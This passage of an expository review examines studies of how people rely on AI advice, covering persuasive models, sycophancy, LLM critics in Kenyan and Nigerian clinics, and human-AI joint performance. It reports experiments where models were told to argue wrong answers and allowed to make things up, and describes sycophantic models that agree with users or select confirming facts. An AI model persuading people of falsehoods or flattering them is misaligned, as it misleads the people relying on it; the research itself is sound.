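Most of these participants read a single prepared answer, but participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) talked to the model. They answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

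In one of the experiments, with 420 students and GPT-4.5, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The model argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of participants switched to it. Only 17% switched when a message labelled as coming from an LLM assistant gave the same wrong answer without an argument.

The wrong answer was the same, so the conversation clearly made it harder to reject. But reasons, fluent wording and the chance to reply all came with the conversation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The model's replies were also meant to persuade people, unlike those of an assistant that makes an honest mistake.

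Earlier questions in the same experiment gave a different result. Among students who received no feedback, the model persuaded them in 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Bare messages succeeded in 25% of disagreements when they were right and 32% when they were wrong. The d′ was about 0.9 for conversations and −0.2 for bare messages, so the arguments seem to have made people more willing to accept the model's answers and better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

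This comparison was exploratory, and each student was given a model that was either always right or always wrong on these questions. Still, the result would make sense if arguments help people who know something about a subject. A physicist may well find the flaw in a bad argument about momentum that a history student finds convincing. In two other experiments, Jones and colleagues found no sign that true claims were more persuasive than false ones where participants had been least sure of their own answers.

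Practice alone didn't make people more careful. After arguing for four wrong answers in a row, a model still persuaded 48% of people to accept a fifth if they hadn't been told the correct answers, compared with 21% if they had received feedback after each question. Someone who asks an assistant about a headache or a lease may wait weeks for feedback, or never get any.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants received feedback and didn't know in advance which kind of adviser they had. On the last question, which always began with a disagreement, they accepted 63% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 33% of the humans'. They also accepted more of GPT-5's right answers, 78% against 65%. Participants were worse at telling true claims from false ones with GPT-5 (these rates give a d′ of about 0.4, against 0.8 with people), but that difference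 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27).

The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they didn't believe, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. An expert who held a wrong opinion might be as persuasive as GPT-5. None of these experiments compares a language model with an expert system that makes the same mistakes, so they can't show that wrong answers have become harder to reject since the 1990s.

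Studies of political persuasion by language models usually measure how strongly people agree with a statement before and after a conversation. Jones and colleagues put the typical shift in comparable persuasion studies at about 10 percentage points, against 33 points on the final question of their first experiment. The smaller figure is not a 10% rate of accepting errors, because someone can move 10 points on a scale without changing sides. Many political questions also have no correct answer, so a shift on them can't count as overreliance. A model may not change political views as easily as it changes answers to physics puzzles.

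### Is fluent wording itself to blame?

Some studies come close to isolating the effect of fluency, which requires keeping the errors and the reasons the same and changing only how well the text reads.

In two experiments, *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presented the same information to 1,222 people as an encyclopedia page, a chatbot typing out an answer or a recorded voice. Half of the texts contained errors or contradictions. People were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones when they heard them than when they read the page. They also did worse with the chatbot than with the page in the second experiment (p = 0.03), but the difference in the first was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

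Both written versions used the same words, and people found them about equally easy to process, so any harm from the chatbot came from its conversational form. Participants felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when they watched the chatbot type, which might make them trust it as they would normally trust a person in conversation. However, they only watched it and couldn't ask it anything.

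Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, also kept the claims constant, showing 405 people in Poland four health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. People rated the false texts as more credible in the ChatGPT and forum formats than in the article format. Few people would regard a health forum as authoritative, so this too suggests that the conversational format matters more than the machine's reputation. But the experiment had only two false texts, one promoting urine therapy and the other claiming that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication.

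*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that readability matters much. The study varied how warm an assistant was and how closely it tailored its answers to the user. Neither the length nor the readability of the answers predicted how much the assistant persuaded people. This needn't conflict with the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found, because tailoring added only about 21 words to an answer, while the long explanations in their study were many times longer than the shortest ones.

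None of these experiments compares polished and clumsy versions of the same wrong answer. The physician trial doesn't either, because its planted errors all appeared in ChatGPT's recommendations. Fluent wording plausibly lowers people's threshold for accepting an answer, but the evidence is much better for explanations and conversation. Researchers could test the effect of fluency directly and fairly cheaply by rewriting right and wrong answers as either smooth prose or awkward notes without changing the claims. If fluency only affects the threshold, smooth prose should increase acceptance of both kinds of answer and leave d′ the same.

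### When the machine agrees with the user

MYCIN asked physicians for facts about a patient, not for their opinions, so it had little opportunity to adjust its advice to match those opinions. Users often reveal their opinions in the questions they ask a language model. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. It warns that students may defer to a model's feedback without recognising how much that feedback depends on their own earlier answers.

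Agreement with a wrong answer is especially harmful because disagreement prompts people to reconsider. If a person is right 60% of the time and a machine 90%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 questions in 100. If the machine instead agrees with half of the person's wrong answers that it would otherwise have corrected, both will be wrong on 22 questions in 100, and nothing in the exchange will prompt the person to reconsider those answers. Being better at telling the machine's right advice from its wrong advice would help only if the user examined answers she already agreed with.

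Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested this with novices who had misconceptions about a complex problem, comparing a chatbot that endorsed the misconceptions with one that corrected them. People relied more on the endorsing chatbot when they shouldn't have, and only the correcting one significantly improved their performance. 71% didn't notice a difference in sycophancy, and people rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

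A sycophantic model can mislead people without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that when an AI system selected information to fit people's hypotheses, they became more confident but got no closer to the truth. Suppose the technician thinks there is a 50% chance the bearing has seized. The assistant gives her three true facts, each twice as likely to occur with a seized bearing as without one. If she treats them as a fair sample, her odds go from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89%. But if the assistant would have found three supporting facts whatever was wrong with the pump, they aren't evidence that the bearing has seized, and her estimate should stay at 50%.

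The effect of agreement is difficult to separate from the effect of a pleasant manner. Under one set of instructions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant should be warm and confident and express little doubt. Under the "hard-sycophantic" instructions, it should agree with the user's claims and back down when challenged. If people overrely on an assistant that does all of this, any of these qualities could be responsible.

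Warmth may be harmful even when the chatbot doesn't agree with the user. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people agreed with a warm chatbot more often specifically when it was wrong. If warmth raises acceptance of wrong answers but not right ones, it makes people worse at distinguishing between them, which explanations did not do in the experiment with Theta. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely linked with successful persuasion, though it may not have caused the success.

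The expert-system studies give almost no guidance on this question. The expected problem was that people would trust a machine because it looked objective, but a machine that learns what its user thinks and repeats it back poses a different problem.

### Asking questions, comparing answers and checking sources

Users of a language model can question an answer, ask for another or request sources, which might make up for its persuasiveness.

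Kim and colleagues watched 16 people do tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) while thinking aloud. In the first round, people ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's initial answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong, and had people repeat the tasks. The final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, people corrected a mistake, but in two of those ChatGPT had itself switched to the right answer.

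Follow-up questions affected confidence more than accuracy. People became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, but repetition is weak evidence that an answer is right when a model's errors are consistent.

Showing people a second answer can help more. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that showed people a model's two most likely answers on 122 questions where its confidence was low. Compared with working alone, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.21). People did no worse on the questions the model got wrong, so on this evidence two answers were useful and not harmful, although the paper treats the difference between the two gains as a sign of overreliance.

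In the experiment with Theta, sources improved discrimination the most. They raised agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, while the threshold hardly changed. When people clicked on a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right one 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked. The links were also real and relevant, which isn't always true of the sources a model gives.

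Being able to check an answer therefore helps less than it seems to. *The Decision to Verify* found that people who could check facts still overrelied, and that some of them checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who had search results or a model's explanations still made wrong judgments and were fairly confident in them, at over 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

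One option is to show users the evidence without the model's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help with fact-checking, on cases where the model wasn't very confident. Only evidence shown alongside search results helped when the model was right without hurting when it was wrong. It raised people's accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on the cases the model judged correctly.

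Users may not like getting sources without an explanation. Adding an explanation raised people's average rating of Theta's justification from 4.5 to 6.0 out of 7 when its answer was right, and from 3.9 to 5.4 when it was wrong. A developer who chose a design by these ratings would restore the explanation.

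## Is it better for the machine to criticise the user's answer than to supply one?

Showing people evidence without a verdict leaves them to work out the answer themselves. In critiquing, which Woods favoured in 1985, the user also answers first, but a program called a critic then displays any faults it finds in the user's work. A group at Ohio State University later tested critiquing on a difficult laboratory task.

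### How the Antibody Identification Assistant worked

Before a transfusion, a medical technologist must identify the antibodies in the patient's blood, because some attack donated red cells. She mixes the patient's serum with red cells from several donors and records which cells react. A table called a panel lists the antigens, or surface markers, on each donor's cells. She then works by elimination. If cells with the K antigen did not react, the patient probably has no antibody to K (anti-K), so she crosses it out. The antibodies left at the end should explain all the reactions.

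With the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA), the technologist marked up the panel on a screen, and the program checked her marks as she worked and interrupted with a comment when it found a problem. If she crossed out anti-K because of a cell that did react, a message appeared because this broke the rule for elimination. If she settled on anti-E without having considered anti-K, the message was about the omission. If she settled on anti-E but one of the reacting cells had no E antigen, the message was that her conclusion did not fit the data. She did the analysis herself throughout and decided what to do about each comment.

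Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used the critic with a control group who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). The fuller 1999 account, *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support*, reports that the critic eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the cases, but not in the fourth, which the program's knowledge did not cover.

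This is much stronger statistical evidence than the flight-planner experiment produced. But the control group had no help, so the result shows that a critic is better than no help, not that it is better than a machine that supplies answers.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (1996), a pilot study by the same group, came closer to that comparison. Each of 32 certified technologists used a computer that either completed parts of the analysis on request or criticised the analysis as they did it themselves. The design that completed parts of the analysis led to 29% more errors. That supports critiquing, but a pilot with 32 people gives only a rough idea of the size of the difference. The computer also completed only parts of the analysis, whereas a language-model assistant will usually supply the whole answer.

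### Why a critic might do less harm

The Ohio State group wanted technologists to stay "in the loop" by applying their own expertise. A technologist who has already formed a view can compare the machine's comment with it. The timing may also help, because the machine can comment on a wrong elimination before she bases the rest of her analysis on it.

A critic should also do less damage on cases it doesn't cover. Suppose the technician finds the plastic in the water pump and enters that as her diagnosis. If the critic has no rule about plastic, no comment appears and her correct answer stands. The expert system would have told her to replace the bearing. A critic can also work with less knowledge than a program that has to produce a diagnosis. A single rule about looking inside the pump before ordering a bearing would catch many mistakes without its author having to list everything that might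 get stuck.

A simple model shows when critiquing pays off. Let p be the chance that the user's first answer is right, h the chance that the critic flags a wrong answer, and f the chance that it flags a right one. After a flag, the user corrects a wrong answer with probability r and abandons a right one with probability s. Then

$$\text{accuracy with critic} = p(1-fs) + (1-p)hr$$

A critic improves accuracy only if the errors it leads users to correct outnumber the right answers it leads them to abandon. If it never flags an answer, the users' accuracy is unchanged.

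Suppose a user is right 75% of the time, and the critic flags 80% of her wrong answers and 10% of her right ones. If she corrects half of the flagged errors and abandons 30% of the flagged right answers, her accuracy rises to about 83%. A user who starts at 95% and reacts the same way would drop slightly, to about 94%, because about 70% of the flags she sees would be false. A real expert would probably handle false flags better, but she would still have to spend time reading them.

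The model leaves out the danger that users may take the absence of a comment as approval. If that stops them from checking their work, even a critic that never flags anything can do harm.

### A language model as critic in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a modern critiquing tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o. Its users were clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after three years of academic training and a year's internship.

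The clinical officer fills in the patient's electronic record as usual. When she moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that she can open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can still keep her original decision.

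The timing of the check mattered. Penda first ran it when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. An earlier version that commented only on request also had limited success, because clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new tool to 57 randomly chosen clinicians and compared them with 49 who didn't have it. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The results below are for the main study period, which began in March. The last column is calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues reported.

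| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Approximate error rate without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% and 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% and 49% |

The critic helped but did not come close to eliminating errors, whereas AIDA eliminated them in three cases. Scoring may explain part of the gap. An antibody is either present or not, but physicians who rated the same Nairobi visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the Nairobi study and took part in the analysis.

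### Ignored comments and false alarms

With the tool, treatment errors fell by about 4% in the first month, a change that could easily be due to chance. The software also generated alerts for the control group without displaying them, so the researchers could compare how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits did in both groups. Many clinicians apparently didn't see the alerts or didn't act on them.

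Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. The gains in the table therefore come from a critic combined with active management, which an employer can organise but someone using an assistant at home does not have.

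Some of the alerts were unhelpful. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Other clinicians mentioned errors and recommendations that kept changing. During testing, acknowledging one alert could trigger a check of half-written notes, which produced another inappropriate alert. Clinicians may start to ignore alerts that interrupt them too often, so Penda fixed that fault and made the tool less strict about missing details in the patient's history.

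The colours did carry useful information. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended with a green tick. Penda added the tick so that clinicians wouldn't wait for an alert that wasn't coming, but it could easily give them false reassurance when a third of those visits had a treatment error.

As the study went on, the share of visits that began with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the control group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which would be an advantage over a machine that only supplies answers. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes in a way that avoided alerts. Their notes did get longer, and the physicians who judged the visits saw only the records.

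### Better notes or better care?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda that tracked patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025, and the critic again used GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the critic and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the critic, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

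The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, so neither is good evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the true effect was between 13 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one would still matter across many visits. The records again looked better with the critic. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

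An average can also hide rare cases in which a comment matters a great deal. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent one child home if she had not used the tool. Instead, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified 72% of the time. For these serious alerts, underreliance was a much bigger problem than false alarms. Unlike the earlier study, the trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to respond.

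Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found less benefit at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. They wrote a complete care plan for each one, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual care. The physician later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. (Because of a software error, the researchers used these ratings only for patients seen after 25 February.)

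The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients after feedback from the critic, and in 95% of visits they said the feedback helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The revised plans left out necessary medications slightly less often, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless, about 10 per 100 patients instead of 8.

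When academic physicians read only the records of 59 selected patients, the share of plans they rated as having an error fell by 16 percentage points. In the ratings of the physicians who had met those patients, it fell by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The academics had more training and may have given more weight to long-term risks such as high blood pressure. Comments on a written record may also improve the record more than the care. The reductions in error at Penda are also based on ratings of written records, so they may overstate the benefit to patients.

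### Users still have to filter the comments

When a machine critiques people's answers, they still have to filter its comments, even though critiquing is supposed to relieve them of filtering its solutions. The model in Kano suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect.

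Health workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. That gives a d′ of only about 0.1, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart, even though their training for the study had warned them that the feedback might be wrong. The d′ was higher for general advice to patients (about 0.8) and prescriptions (about 0.4) than for laboratory tests (about 0.1). These figures are approximate, because GPT-5 classified the suggestions and the physician's plan was taken as correct.

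Users can also misapply a good comment. In one case, the model advised a health worker to start treatment only if a malaria test was positive, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

The critic in Kano also had a harder task than AIDA. A blood panel contains most of the data needed to check the technologist's reasoning, and the rules for reading it are fairly definite. A critic that reads clinical notes has no information about symptoms that the health worker failed to ask about or write down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physicians' observations instead, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so missing information was only part of the problem.

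### Does it matter who answers first?

One argument for having the user answer first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order in which 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4 gave their opinions. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

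In one group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional sources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which gave its own analysis and critiqued both sets of diagnoses. The other 27 physicians saw the system's analysis before they answered, and could then get the same kind of critique.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional sources only | 75% |
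| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both groups did better than physicians without AI. The three-point difference between them could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for a patient, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). If answering first has a large general advantage, it should have appeared here, but the results lean towards seeing the model's answer first.

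The trial provides less evidence about protection from bad advice. The model scored higher than the physicians did without it, so a physician who anchored on its answer would often benefit. The researchers planted no errors in its advice. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after they consulted the model. The group that saw the model's answer first had no earlier answers to compare, so there is no comparable figure for how often the model made their answers worse.

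Both groups also received the model's own diagnoses and could get a critique, so the trial compares two orders of presenting opinions rather than comparing criticism with a supplied answer. The Kenyan and Nigerian critics also combined criticism with answers, because their comments usually suggested an action, such as "consider this drug instead".

### When the critic anchors on the user

Everett and colleagues found clearer signs of anchoring in the model than in the physicians. When the physician answered first, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 cases. When the model answered first, the lists overlapped completely in only 3% of 29 matched cases. The model sometimes followed the physician's answers despite instructions to disregard them.

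A language model that has read the user's answer may repeat a mistake in it or fail to object to it. AIDA did not have this problem, because its rules stayed the same when a technologist made a mistake. The user may also take the model's agreement as independent confirmation. Designers could reduce this risk by having the model analyse the case before it sees the user's answer, then write the critique using both its analysis and the answer. The user would still answer first, but that answer would not influence the model's analysis.

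A user can also argue with a language model's comments. In one session, a physician objected that the case description did not mention a fever, and the model correctly withdrew its claim that the patient had one. But a sycophantic model may also withdraw a valid objection. AI Consult gave clinicians less opportunity to talk the model out of an objection, because they responded by changing the record rather than replying. They could still reword the record until the alert disappeared, without changing the patient's care.

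Users also don't always answer first when asked to. Six physicians in the group that was supposed to answer first did not always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. Once the researchers excluded those six, physicians who answered first took about a minute and a half longer per case than the others. That is a small delay for a difficult diagnosis, but people are unlikely to accept it for every question they ask an assistant.

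### Which users would benefit?

Critiquing seems most useful for trained people who would do the work anyway, make a fair number of mistakes and know enough to correct them. The technologists and Penda's clinical officers fit this description. A programmer with draft code or a lawyer with a draft contract probably does too. Having an answer of one's own is not enough. The health workers in Kano had a draft and made many mistakes, but they could hardly tell which comments to follow.

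People who rarely make mistakes need a critic with very few false alarms. For them, a narrow check for serious omissions may be better than general comments on everything they write.

Many people come to an assistant because they have no answer. Suppose someone guesses correctly 30% of the time and, when the critic in the earlier example flags her answer, corrects only 10% of her errors and abandons 60% of her right answers. The critic would raise her accuracy only to about 34%, while copying a machine that is right 90% of the time would raise it to 90%. Her first guess could even make the machine's answer worse if the model anchors on it. An assistant would help someone with a severe headache more by asking about other symptoms than by demanding a diagnosis.

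Having the machine criticise the user's answer therefore also helps with language models in some professional work, at least compared with no machine help. It is much less certain that criticism is better than a supplied answer. The main evidence for this is the 1996 pilot, and neither Penda nor the clinics in Kano tested having the same model answer first. A fair test would randomly assign people to receive either comments or answers from one model, include some cases the model got wrong, and count people's right and wrong final decisions.

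## Does a more accurate machine make the old warnings matter less?

The warnings from the expert-system period were mostly about accepting bad advice. Users of a machine that seldom gives bad advice have fewer chances to make that mistake, and when they overrule the machine, they will usually be rejecting a right answer. Many users may therefore do best to accept an assistant's answers, because their corrections would do more harm than good.

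There is a serious argument that the old warnings matter less now that models are stronger. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with several models on 150 primary-care cases. About 21% of the physicians' responses were rated poor or very poor, compared with 14% for Gemini, 7% for GPT and 5% for Claude Opus. On a 100-point scale for initial treatment, the physicians averaged 61 and Claude Opus averaged 87. But the study didn't test physicians working with a model, and a strong model doesn't guarantee that the two will perform well together.

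### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose a machine is right in 70 of 100 cases and its user catches 60% of its errors. She catches 18 of the 30 and accepts 12. Another user has a machine that is right in 95 cases, but she catches only 20% of its errors. She catches one of the five and accepts four. In general, if the machine is right with probability m and the user catches a share k of its errors, then

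$$\text{accepted errors per 100 cases} = 100\,(1-m)(1-k)$$

The user of the stronger machine is much less vigilant but accepts a third as many errors, four instead of 12. She is worse off only if her errors are, on average, more than three times as harmful as the other user's.

Users also reject right answers. Suppose the user of the weaker machine rejects 15% of them, which gives her a d′ of about 1.3. The user of the stronger machine rejects 10%, for a d′ of about 0.44, close to what Berger and colleagues found in their ten datasets. If every question is yes-or-no, rejecting the machine's answer always turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

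| Per 100 yes-or-no cases | Machine right in 70 | Machine right in 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the user accepts | 12 | 4 |
| Right answers the user rejects | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong final answers | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Wrong final answers if she had copied everything | 30 | 5 |

The user paired with the stronger machine still does better overall. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as one of the weaker machine's errors, the break-even point rises only slightly, from 3 times that harm to 3.25 times. But while checking helps the user of the weaker machine, it harms the user of the stronger one, who catches one error but rejects nine or ten right answers.

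If all mistakes are equally serious, checking is worthwhile only if she rejects at most one of the 95 right answers for the one error she catches. That would require a d′ of about 1.5. So people must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve on a more accurate machine, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known example of people failing to benefit from a strong model. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. The cases came from a set that other researchers had used in 1994 to test four computer diagnostic systems. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 should not have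 seen them in training.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual sources | 74% |
| Physicians with usual sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, though the interval was wide (2 to 30).

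All 22 physicians whose chat logs survived had used the tool. Proposed explanations include poor prompts, sticking to a first impression, and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial tested none of them.

The gap between 76% and 92% probably overstates what the physicians could have gained by copying. The researchers refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone, and the physicians had no training in writing prompts. Much of the score came from listing findings for and against three diagnoses, and a language model can fill in that list more fully than a physician with about ten minutes per case. On the final diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of giving an at least partly correct answer (0.9 to 4.0), so the tool may have helped with the most important part of the task.

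### Newer trials, up to GPT-5

Physicians using a model did better in later studies. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. The disappointing 2023 result prompted *From Tool to Teammate*, which tested whether the physician or the model should answer first. Both groups of physicians came within a few points of the model's score.

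The format of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians' accuracy rose by 5.0 points with the model's standard answer and by 2.5 points with a list of possible diagnoses, but either increase could be due to chance.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5, though it too is now well behind the best. The 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France, were given difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer. An answer could list up to three diagnoses and counted as right if one of them was correct.

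Participants without AI were right 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those with GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Before seeing any suggestion, the AI group was right only 25.4% of the time. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so this low initial score may reflect less effort on answers that the AI group knew they could revise. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

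In 178 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a bad suggestion, but the 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so this doesn't show how often people resisted bad advice. If participants had copied every suggestion, about 77% of their answers would have been right. Underreliance therefore led to far more wrong answers than overreliance among these specialists, much as it did among the members of the public given ten medical scenarios.

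Bentegeac and colleagues attribute the missed corrections to a failure of uptake and recommend better interfaces and training. They point to a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. That comparison doesn't show how much the course contributed.

Users accept some errors that the machine did not really cause. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, a product built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the product. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the product and 62.3%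 without it.

When the product's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and even if it is real, most of these errors would have happened anyway. Counting every accepted error therefore overstates the harm a machine does when people find the same cases hard.

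### Does the pair beat its better member?

The average result in the largest collection of evidence on generative AI supports Woods's pessimism about joint performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. They expressed differences in units of standard deviation so they could pool results from different tests.

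People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61). But they fell 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52) short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a shortfall of 0.23. The new interval includes 0.23 but not zero, so the shortfall remains, and there is no good evidence that it has grown.

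The shortfall is based on only 171 of the results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Those results varied widely, and the shortfall dropped to 0.20 when the researchers excluded outliers. The standard is demanding, since users don't know beforehand whether they or the machine will do better. The analysis also lags behind the newest models because it included only peer-reviewed papers.

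The evidence from clinical medicine is even thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In these studies, clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

In an experiment cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI was right 73% of the time, people using it 69% and people alone 55%. A simple explanation, which was the researchers' hypothesis, is that people who are worse at the task than the machine are also likely to be bad at judging when it is wrong.

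Whether a person working with a model beats the model alone can depend on the analysis. Two papers from November 2026 reached different answers using the same dataset, in which over 600 people answered multiple-choice questions alone and with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, which was right 71% of the time. People who were right 55.5% of the time on their own also gained 16 points with Llama, although Llama alone was right only 39% of the time.

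*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead placed GPT-4o in the range where the AI alone does better than a person and the AI together. The results may disagree because Kong and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine evidence, while Riedl and Weidmann's figures for the AI and the pair are plain averages. Kong and colleagues estimated that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Correcting this would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

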